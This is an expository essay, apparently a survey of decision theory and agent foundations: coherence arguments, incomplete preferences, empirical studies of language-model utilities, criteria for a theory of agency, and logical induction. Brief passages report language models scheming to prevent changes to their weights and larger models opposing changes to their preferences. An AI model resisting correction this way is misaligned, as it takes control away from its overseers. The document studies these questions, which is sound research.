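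Yudkowsky uses similar examples for probabilities. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will swap an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose a fifth of an apple however the coin lands.

For independence, he adapts Allais's choices. A switch is set to A, and someone is about to toss a coin. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays a million dollars if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of five million if it is at B. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of one million and B to a 45% chance of five million. Many people prefer B and would pay a penny to move the switch. But if the coin lands tails, A now guarantees a million dollars, and the same people would pay another penny to move the switch back. The pump fails on an agent that foresees this and either declines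 to pay the first penny or resolves to leave the switch at B.

Another example starts from a goal instead of a set of preferences. A hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down ten dialysis machines that cost $100,000 each and would each save three lives. He could have saved 30 people with the same money. To avoid mistakes like this, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he has no figure in mind. For example, he could accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject everything that costs more. There are exceptions for options too big for his budget.

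Yudkowsky says expected utility is the only framework with such a large family of theorems pointing to it. But he says in a footnote that his own examples are only intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems people usually cite and argued that none of them establishes the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker all derive a utility function from axioms, and none of them is about losses. Arguments like the one about the coin show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can lose for certain, but they don't constrain its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, it shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possibility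 a nonzero probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

One commenter replied that every theorem has assumptions and that nobody should expect a plain-English summary to list them all. The two ended up agreeing about what the theorems prove and disagreeing only about whether other people had been making a serious mistake.

A defender can offer a separate money pump for each axiom instead of a single theorem. Johan Gustafsson published a full set in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The small theorem above assumes it too, because $m(x,y)$ is a number for every pair of options. The defence therefore depends heavily on whether an agent with incomplete preferences has to lose money.

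### A trade that loses only if the agent forgets

Suppose someone has won a week in the mountains with $100 of spending money (A). They could instead have a week by the sea (B). They prefer A to the same mountain week with $90 (A-minus), but have no preference between B and either mountain holiday.

Philosophers call this a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. If they were indifferent between A and B, they would prefer B to A-minus, because A-minus is ten dollars worse than A. Instead, they prefer neither. Completeness rules out such gaps, but a committee that changes course only when every member agrees would have them.

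Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such cases in 1997. Someone offers the holidaymaker B in exchange for A, and the holidaymaker, with no preference either way, accepts. They then accept a swap of B for A-minus, which leaves them with their original holiday and ten dollars less.

The pizza eater prefers what they get in each trade to what they give up. The holidaymaker has no such preference in either trade, so they could just as well have refused. To prevent the loss, Thornley suggests a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Someone who follows it and has given up A will refuse A-minus and go to the sea.

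Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could make it act against its preferences only if Y is worse than X, so that the rule forbids Y, and Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X. Since both later options are worse than X, an agent that planned ahead would have kept X.

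A drawback of the rule is that the agent's choices now depend on its past. Someone who started with the seaside holiday and never had A may still swap it for A-minus. The rule also makes the agent look, in one sense, more like an expected-utility maximiser. Once the holidaymaker has given up A, they behave just like someone who likes the sea at least as much as the mountains with $100. But an observer who inferred this preference could be wrong about what the holidaymaker would do next year.

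Thornley's argument shows that an agent can avoid these losses without complete preferences. Capable agents might still end up with complete preferences for some other reason, for example if developers train them to maximise a single numerical reward.

### Can any behaviour count against the theory?

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the alignment researcher Rohin Shah with a different objection, that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others. Kosoy's stone, lying still, is a simple case. If such utility functions are allowed, the pizza eater also maximises expected utility, with one that gives the top score to holding each slice in turn and ending up 15 cents poorer. The conclusion of the coherence argument is then true of every agent, capable or not, so we can't use it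 to predict anything.

Katja Grace gives a more ordinary example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. People pay to fly somewhere and then pay to fly home. They wouldn't be worried if an airline claimed to have money-pumped them, because they wanted the trip.

The argument has content only if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend only on the state of the world at the end, paying to get back to the same slice is clearly a mistake. By that standard, keeping a promise at some expense is also a mistake if it leaves the world no better, though we wouldn't usually call that incoherent. If the utility function can depend on the whole history, keeping the promise can maximise utility, but so can any other behaviour.

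Yudkowsky's examples avoid the problem because he specifies what each agent wants. The administrator cares only about the number of lives saved, so wasting money is a mistake by his own standards. The argument then applies only to agents that already want such things, and showing that an AI system will want them takes a separate argument. AI Impacts similarly points out that an entity may face no pressure to become coherent if it has no preferences that its choices could thwart. Grace still thinks there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

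### Do minds grow into such agents?

Even if the coherence argument fails as a proof, it could still be right that minds tend to become expected-utility maximisers. But *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern) suggests there may be several simple, self-reinforcing patterns a mind could settle into. People who think rational agents maximise expected utility may try to become more like such agents, while people with a different ideal may move towards that instead.

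An economy may be an example of a different pattern. Suppose two farmers have $100 each and bid against each other over what to plant on shared land. If a flood is impossible, they have equal influence. If a flood is possible and only one farmer fears it, he may spend $60 on insurance. Then if the flood doesn't come, he has $40 to bid against the other's $100, and most of the land goes to the other farmer's crop. So what the economy produces in a dry year depends on whether there might have been a flood, and an agent that satisfied independence wouldn't behave like this. Economies also have no fixed utility function, because wealth moves between people with different goals, yet they get better at producing things over time.

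An economy is an imperfect example, because there is no good mathematical theory of how it protects itself from invaders and thieves. But there is also no good theory of how an expected-utility maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its own processor.

In the discussion under that post, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that what matters is whether an agent cares about the future. He thinks that caring about the future is enough to give an agent reasons to seek power and protect its goals, and that a mind with no preferences about the future wouldn't seem intelligent. But an agent can also care about following norms or being helpful, and Byrnes doubts that those concerns would disappear as it became more intelligent. He is more worried about competition, because other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more influence over it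 than agents that also care about other things.

The post leaves open whether this would make such agents take over. A mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might find it easier to create researchers who enjoy mathematics in general than to supervise researchers who share its narrow goal. If so, it would fill the world with minds unlike itself.

Evolution has been optimising animals for hundreds of millions of years, and they still aren't much like expected-utility maximisers, which is some evidence that capable agents don't have to be. This may be partly because computation uses energy. AI systems have much more computing power, so they might turn out differently. Language models do sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, as a maximiser in a story would, but they may have learned this from people's stories and predictions about AI.

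### A utility function for a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for utility functions in 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option.

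They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, chosen so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

$$\Pr(\text{the model picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s)$$

Here $d$ is the average utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, $s$ is the square root of the sum of their variances, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If two outcomes have average utilities that differ by 1 and variances of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

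Larger models fit this formula better and had fewer cycles like the pizza eater's. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The more capable the model, the closer its utility for a lottery was to the average utility of the prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

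Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences had changed, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument about preserving goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

The experiment can't show whether a model's preferences are complete in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness and found that larger models were more decisive. But the holidaymaker would also give an answer if told to reply only "A" or "B". To find a gap, an experimenter would have to add or remove ten dollars and see whether the choice changed.

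### One ranking or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) disputes the assumption that a model has one ranking of the options and that its inconsistencies are random noise. Seven open-weight models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people should be sacrificed to a runaway car. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

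If noise affects every item equally, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

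The general test is slightly unfair to Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula gives each outcome its own variance and so allows some violations of the 80% rule. But the formula doesn't allow a cycle like the one about the athlete, because the model must choose the outcome with the higher average utility more than half the time, and a ranking by average utility can't contain a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it ranks three options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Committee votes can produce the same kind of cycle. For choices about whom to sacrifice, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was about 2.6 for a group of people.

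Each ranking may not be a separate set of values, because ignorance can produce the same pattern. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of almost 5 for the sizes of cities, where only one ranking is correct. All seven models are also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues' claims are strongest for large ones. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. But the models failed a different test of consistency, which requires that adding a third option not affect how the first two compare.

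Expected utility theory also needs more than a consistent ranking. The umbrella example showed that the spacing between utilities matters as well as their order. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's judgments of this spacing were consistent when measured in dollars. They described a traveller or tenant to a model and asked how much that person would pay. Suppose the model answers $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and the hotel charges $180 for both. If its judgments are consistent, it should also say, when asked directly, that the second room could cost $60 more before the person stopped preferring it.

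None of the six models they tested, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, was consistent in this way. Even the best-fitting set of values was typically off by 2 to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45% for hotel rooms. In 2 to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the models clearly favoured opposite options under the two ways of asking. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so a model could have consistent preferences of its own and still do badly. Ford and colleagues also note that people give inconsistent answers to such questions, but didn't test whether the models were any worse.

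*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) told models to maximise money before testing them on continuity and independence. Passing shows that a model can follow the axioms when given a goal, but it may have no such goal otherwise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and aren't evidence of a stable utility function.

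### Do the preferences affect anything else?

Perhaps a model has a consistent ranking when asked for one, but doesn't use it for anything else. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure on seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

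The models could have done better work, since entries they wrote after Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without the encouragement. The sponsor also affected their work, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. So the models responded to some consequences, but not to the ones they should have found attractive given their own rankings.

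An expected-utility maximiser that cared about these outcomes and believed in the sponsor would have tried harder. The models may have assumed that the competition was fictional, though that wouldn't explain why harmful causes made a difference. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did predict which charities they recommended and what they refused to do. The results for the quality of the models' work were mixed.

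*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison using games. It estimates how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, and uses those weights to predict the model's choices in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff.

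### Is a more capable model less of a mess?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail. A model might fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by doing something different each time. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an incoherence of 0, and a model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has an incoherence of 1. If a model answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is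 4/13, or about 0.31. (For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used an equivalent division based on probabilities.)

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about the same or slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

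*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result about long reasoning. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more answers seem plausible than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would vary more regardless of the model.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that in most of the experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. He also points out that a model that hardly ever makes mistakes could still score as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random. Such a model could be far more capable than any person and pursue its goals very effectively.

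One of the researchers replied under the critique that larger models were clearly more incoherent in two of the three settings where the team had studied size or intelligence. But one of those settings was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence, and the other used small models trained to imitate an optimiser. The results for existing language models were mixed. The team also agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and now calls the measure "error-incoherence".

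Error-incoherence is nearly unrelated to the kind of incoherence that money pumps exploit. If the pizza eater repeats the same cycle of trades every time, their behaviour has no variance, so they score as perfectly coherent while losing all their money. An expected-utility maximiser that makes random arithmetic errors could get the worst possible score.

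## What would count as success

If capable agents don't have to maximise expected utility, a more general theory would help us understand strong agents as well as weak ones. Researchers haven't agreed on how to recognise such a theory, but between them have proposed six tests. A theory could fail any of them, although some are easier to pass than they look.

### Recovering expected utility theory

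Altair writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that a new theory should still explain whatever the older theories explain well. For a theory of limited agents, this means the agents should behave more and more like expected-utility maximisers as their limits are removed. The theory fails if agents with unlimited resources still behave differently from expected-utility maximisers.

Information-theoretic bounded rationality passes this test for single choices. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, motivate it with an antelope that has just seen a predator. If the antelope compared every escape route, the predator would eat it before it finished. So they give the agent a default policy, which is how it acts without thinking, and charge it for departing from that default. Let $u_i$ be the utility of option $i$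 and $q_i$ the chance that the agent picks it by default. After thinking, the agent picks each option with a new probability $p_i$, and it chooses these probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_i p_i u_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence of the new probabilities from the default policy, which is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as it moves away. The number $\beta$ measures how cheap thinking is. The solution is

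$$p_i = \frac{q_i\,e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\beta u_j}}$$

Suppose there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and the default is to pick each half the time.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking the better option | Cost of deciding | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ortega and Braun derive the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities from three conditions. The cost must depend only on how probable the remaining possibilities were beforehand, it must be higher when they were less probable, and it must be the same whether the narrowing takes one step or two. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. Narrowing eight equally likely routes to one therefore has three times the cost of narrowing two to one, because it takes three halvings.

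An agent can follow this rule without comparing all its options. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which the agent draws an option at random from its default policy, accepts it with a probability that rises with the option's utility, and draws again if it rejects the option. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the agent always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one 37% of the time. The paper applies the method to a million options and points out that its performance depends on $\beta$ and the distribution of utilities, but not on the number of options.

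Passing the test this way is not much of an achievement, though. We could replace the divergence with the number of letters in each option's name, and the agent would still maximise expected utility when $\beta$ was infinite. We also have to specify which limits we are removing. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* allows for agents that can search only some policies. If the best policy isn't among those, no amount of resources will make the agent choose it.

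The test is more useful for checking a theory that didn't start from expected utility. Some supporters of active inference, the neuroscience theory in which an agent's goal is a probability distribution, have claimed that expected utility theory is a special case of it. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) examines the evidence for this claim. One published comparison uses a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm, a penalty of 1 in the other, and a cue that shows which is which. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it enters. An expected-utility maximiser would check the cue first, because checking has an expected utility of 1 and guessing has an expected utility of 0. The comparison wrongly reports that only the active inference agent would check.

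Kuhn also describes a paraglider who can try for a 1 km summit with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5 km summit with a 40% chance. The active inference agent is indifferent. Expected utility theory allows for that, but also for a cautious paraglider who prefers the lower summit and a bold one who prefers the higher. If we add Ortega and Braun's cost of deciding to expected utility theory, it agrees with active inference whenever the agent can see the state of the world, and differs slightly when the agent can't.

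### Sorting the hard examples

A theory of agents should also give sensible answers about particular systems. Altair's list of examples includes a rolling ball, a bottle cap, a gas, evolution, human beings, numerical optimisation, oracle AIs and the entire universe. They are awkward for his rough definition of optimisation as steering a system into a small region of its possible states. A ball reaches the bottom of a hill from many starting points, but we may not want to call it an optimiser. A bottle cap confines water to a small region without doing anything. An oracle AI, which only answers questions, may search very hard for an answer without changing anything outside itself until someone reads it.

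Altair wants a theory to clarify these cases but doesn't list the right answers, so a theory can't easily fail his version of the test. In the discussion under *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth asks more specifically in what sense *E. coli* approximates a Bayesian expected-utility maximiser and a rock doesn't. A theory fails if it can't distinguish the two, or if it distinguishes them only because someone picked a convenient utility function for the bacterium.

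To avoid that, Wentworth would derive the utilities and probabilities from the trade-offs an agent accepts, much as traders derive probabilities from prices. If a ticket that pays £1 when a share ends the month above £100 costs 30p, the implied probability is roughly 30%. Now suppose a bacterium gives up one unit of sugar for two of amino acid in one place, but gives up five units of amino acid for one of sugar elsewhere. It could have had three more units of amino acid and just as much sugar by doing the opposite in both places, so no fixed values for sugar and amino acid fit its behaviour. A real bacterium might pass or fail this check, but the check can't be applied to a rock, because a rock makes no trade-offs.

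One commenter on Altair's agenda doubted that any sharp classification would be useful. In a scheme by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, even a rock can count as inferring its own state, and every interesting intelligent system falls into the top category. A theory that measured degrees of agency might be more useful.

### Definitions that survive optimisation

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) calls for definitions of concepts such as "goal" and "optimiser" that remain adequate under strong optimisation. A definition fails this test if optimisation can find something that satisfies it but lacks the property we cared about. Wentworth illustrates the problem with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. Both measures had seemed reasonable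 until the factory started optimising for them.

His example of a definition that passes is *mutual information*. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. If they only ensure that the radio output has zero correlation with those signals, an adversary may still be able to read them. For example, if the internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the radio emits its square, the correlation is zero, but an output of 0 reveals the signal exactly. If the engineers instead ensure that the mutual information is zero, no analysis of the output can reveal anything about the signal.

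In the discussion under *Why Agent Foundations?*, one reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information. If we toss two fair coins three times each and both happen to give heads, heads, tails, the sample makes them look closely related. Wentworth replied that small errors do little harm. If a measure is always within 0.1 of what we really value, the option that scores highest on it is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. The nail factory's measures failed because they were wildly wrong for unusual nails, though accurate for ordinary ones. Another reader pointed out that the engineers may still not know about every output, such as the device's vibrations. The right definition helps them only with the outputs they have included in their model.

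If developers used a definition of "optimiser" to screen AI systems during training, training might favour systems that contain optimisers the definition misses. Wentworth's "acid test" for a definition is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties we expect. Physicists trust their definition of force partly because force equals mass times acceleration in so many experiments. A definition of agency would need similar links to definitions of goals and world models.

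People don't always need such definitions. Markets and reputations solved bad nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. But people got encryption badly wrong many times before they had a theory of it, and Wentworth worries that a misaligned AI system would look fine at first.

### Guarantees for agents that can run

AIXI is optimal on average across possible environments, but that doesn't guarantee it would do well in the actual world. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks for an agent that a real computer could run, with a guarantee of good performance in every environment in some broad class. By this standard, a theory fails if its agents would take too long to choose an action, or if it gives no bound on how much experience they need. Anyone who wants an AI system to learn human values needs to know whether it could do so in a practical amount of time.

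Some known algorithms pass a narrow version of this test. In a world with few states, where the agent can always get back to where it was, they come close to the best policy for their starting probabilities within a reasonable time. Kosoy considers such worlds much too simple, and in the real world some mistakes can't be undone. When a world allows irreversible mistakes, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always works.

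Some guarantees are also too strong for any agent to meet. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a good state forever, the other leads to a bad state forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Whatever it does, it will do badly in one of the two possible worlds. Or suppose the agent gets a reward only after typing a 20-digit binary password. This world takes little more than 20 bits to describe, and an agent that knew the password could type it in 20 keystrokes, but an agent that has to guess it will need about half a million tries on average. Kosoy regards both difficulties as faults in the usual kind of guarantee, not in the agent, so part of her project is to work out which guarantees are reasonable to demand.

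### Existing systems and new designs

Critics of agent foundations often ask for predictions about systems that people can study today. In a comment on Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test. Altair replied that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and Showell asked to see some of those predictions.

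Cole Wyeth predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution without extra training, and later reported that they were. The prediction could have been wrong, so the result is some evidence of success. But it concerns learning rather than the choice of actions, and Wyeth describes the connection with Solomonoff's theory as very loose.

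Researchers have also applied information-theoretic bounded rationality to people. In *Analyzing Abstraction and Hierarchical Decision-Making in Absolute Identification by Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, people sorted ellipses by roundness into 3, 6 or 12 equal intervals. The model assumes that each person earns as much as possible, given a limit in bits on how far they can depart from their default choices. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* uses a similar model for human movement.

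A good fit in one such experiment may show very little. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time, we can fit that by setting $\beta$ to 1, and if we can also adjust the default policy, we can match any percentage. The model becomes testable when we reuse the fitted values. If $\beta$ is 1 and the default is even, then doubling the difference in utility should raise 73% to 88%. If the person still chooses the better option 73% of the time, the model is wrong or $\beta$ has changed.

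The last test is whether a theory helps someone design or assess an AI system. A theory fails this test if developers who know it make the same decisions, and miss the same faults, as those who don't. Altair chooses research problems partly by whether their solutions could plausibly reduce the risk from AI. One could test a theory directly by training some systems with a hidden goal and some without, then checking whether the theory helps evaluators tell them apart. A theory can help with design without improving safety. For example, Ortega and colleagues' random search is already useful to engineers because many processors can inspect options at once, but it works equally well for a harmful utility function.

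### Where the tests conflict

A theory that covers more kinds of system usually predicts less about each one. If a theory allows any utility function, as with Kosoy's stone, it covers the ball, the bacterium and the person, but it rules out nothing that any of them might do. By contrast, the guarantees for worlds with few states and no irreversible mistakes are precise but apply to almost nothing we care about.

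A theory could combine a general core with extra assumptions for each kind of system, just as physicists combine one law of motion with separate laws for springs and gravity. But when a prediction fails, we may not know whether the core or the extra assumptions are wrong.

Recovering expected utility can conflict with giving guarantees. Suppose a driver in an unfamiliar city can take a shortcut that saves a minute in 99 cities out of 100 but adds half an hour in the other. The shortcut saves about 0.7 minutes on average, so an expected-utility maximiser that cares only about time will take it. But to guarantee arriving no more than five minutes later than the best route would allow, the driver has to stay on the main road. Faster computers don't remove this conflict, though an agent that faces a long series of similar choices may be able to learn enough to avoid it.

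The requirement that a theory fit today's systems can also conflict with the requirement that it survive optimisation. A definition based on current language models might rely on features that later systems lack, just as correlation may be a good measure of leakage only when there is no clever adversary. Altair wrote in August 2025 that he couldn't usefully experiment on existing models because they don't display what he is trying to understand. But a theory that applies only to systems nobody has built can't make predictions that can be checked now.

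### Progress without fast feedback

A reader of Altair's 2023 agenda asked what his feedback loops were and worried about how anyone would know whether he was making real progress. Another reader defended slow work with the example of Einstein, who was puzzling over light at 16 but didn't finish his theory until about ten years later. The first reader agreed that too much emphasis on quick feedback could harm research, but thought people should at least try to speed it up.

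Altair replied that the arguments that AI is dangerous were made before neural networks were obviously useful, and rest on general properties of intelligence and agency. He wants to turn the intuitions behind those arguments into mathematics, prove how a powerful AI system could be safe even in principle, and only then look for versions of existing systems with the same properties. He conceded that this is "a really long feedback loop", and said he regularly checks whether his ideas could still apply to machine learning.

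In his 2025 essay, he wrote that he could hardly think of how experiments would be relevant to his current work. A commenter replied with a longer version of the objection, arguing that most elegant mathematics never turns out to describe anything real and that we hear mainly about the exceptions. Without experiments, a researcher could keep proving correct theorems about the wrong objects and never find out. The commenter added that a theory of agency could be tested on people and current AI systems.

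Altair compares his work to the theory of computation. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out much of that theory without modern computers, and that we already have enough information about agents and lack only understanding. In the comments, he added that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He also said he will look for ways to apply his theory once it makes strong claims, which it did not yet do after more than three years.

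This explains why he isn't running experiments yet, but it doesn't help an outsider distinguish slow progress from none. Some of the other tests could help. Checking whether a proposed theory recovers expected utility takes a few lines of algebra, and anyone can look for a strange case that satisfies a new definition or check the proof of a guarantee. But these checks need a definite proposal, and much of Altair's work comes before that stage. Kosoy judges a theory by whether it is rich, connects with other bodies of knowledge, explains things and is useful in practice, which also takes years to assess. In 2023, Altair set himself a rough schedule. He expected to have something that could become a paper by the end of his third year, and hoped for a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of his sixth, which is 2027.

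## Theories that relax the demands on belief

Two theories are definite enough for these tests. Logical induction drops logical omniscience, the requirement that an agent be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. Infra-Bayesianism drops realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Both change what an agent has to believe and leave its goals mostly unchanged.

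### A market in mathematical claims

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treat degrees of belief as prices. Every day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of a mathematical language, and must buy or sell shares in the sentence at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner is 30% confident that 82,717 is prime, it sets the price at 30 cents.

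Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction releases theorems. In the standard example, it releases on day $n$ every theorem that has a proof of at most $n$ characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic. The reasoner should form good beliefs about these theorems before their proofs appear.

Its opponents are traders, programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. Because the truth of many sentences is not yet known, we value a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that fits the theorems released so far and the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded across all days and all these assignments, but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently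 computable trader exploits.

Suppose the reasoner charges 50 cents a share for "1 + 1 = 2" forever, and the sentence is proved on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than 5 dollars, and once the proof appears it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. If it buys ten shares in each of two sentences, at 20 and 30 cents a share, it pays 5 dollars. Once there is a proof that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even if neither sentence has a proof.

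This is a weaker version of the old argument about sure losses, under which anyone who pays 30 cents for a share in the false claim "82,717 is prime" is irrational. A logical inductor may make that mistake, but it can't keep making it forever on a list of numbers that a fast program could have checked.

### How to set the prices

Setting prices is difficult because traders react to them. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents, a share is worth a dollar, so traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is worth nothing, so they should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling would do one or the other at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

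The algorithm has four steps.

1. **Find prices that defeat a single trader.** If the trader buys $T(p)$ shares at price $p$ (a negative number if it sells), move the price to

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p + T(p))\big)$$

A trader that buys $0.8 - p$ shares when the price is $p$ dollars pushes the price to 80 cents, where it stops trading. With many sentences, we adjust all the prices together, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices is left unchanged by the adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit. A program can't always find these prices exactly, but it can search until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. These gains add up to at most a dollar in total.

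2. **Cap the losses.** Scale down each trader's orders so that it never loses more than a budget of $b$ dollars.

3. **Combine the traders into one firm.** List every efficiently computable trader, and let the $k$-th join on day $k$. The firm gives the $k$-th trader with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, so the third trader with a budget of 4 dollars has a weight of 1/128. If that trader could make unlimited profits, so could the firm, because all the others together lose it at most 2 dollars.

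4. **Set each day's prices against the firm.** By the first step, the firm makes less than a dollar in total. So none of the traders in it exploits the market.

### What a logical inductor learns

The price of each sentence eventually settles. If some price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low, sell it at the next high and gain at least 20 cents every time, without ever holding more than one share. So unlike the beliefs of the Bayesian learner with two false hypotheses about a fair coin, an inductor's beliefs can't swing back and forth forever.

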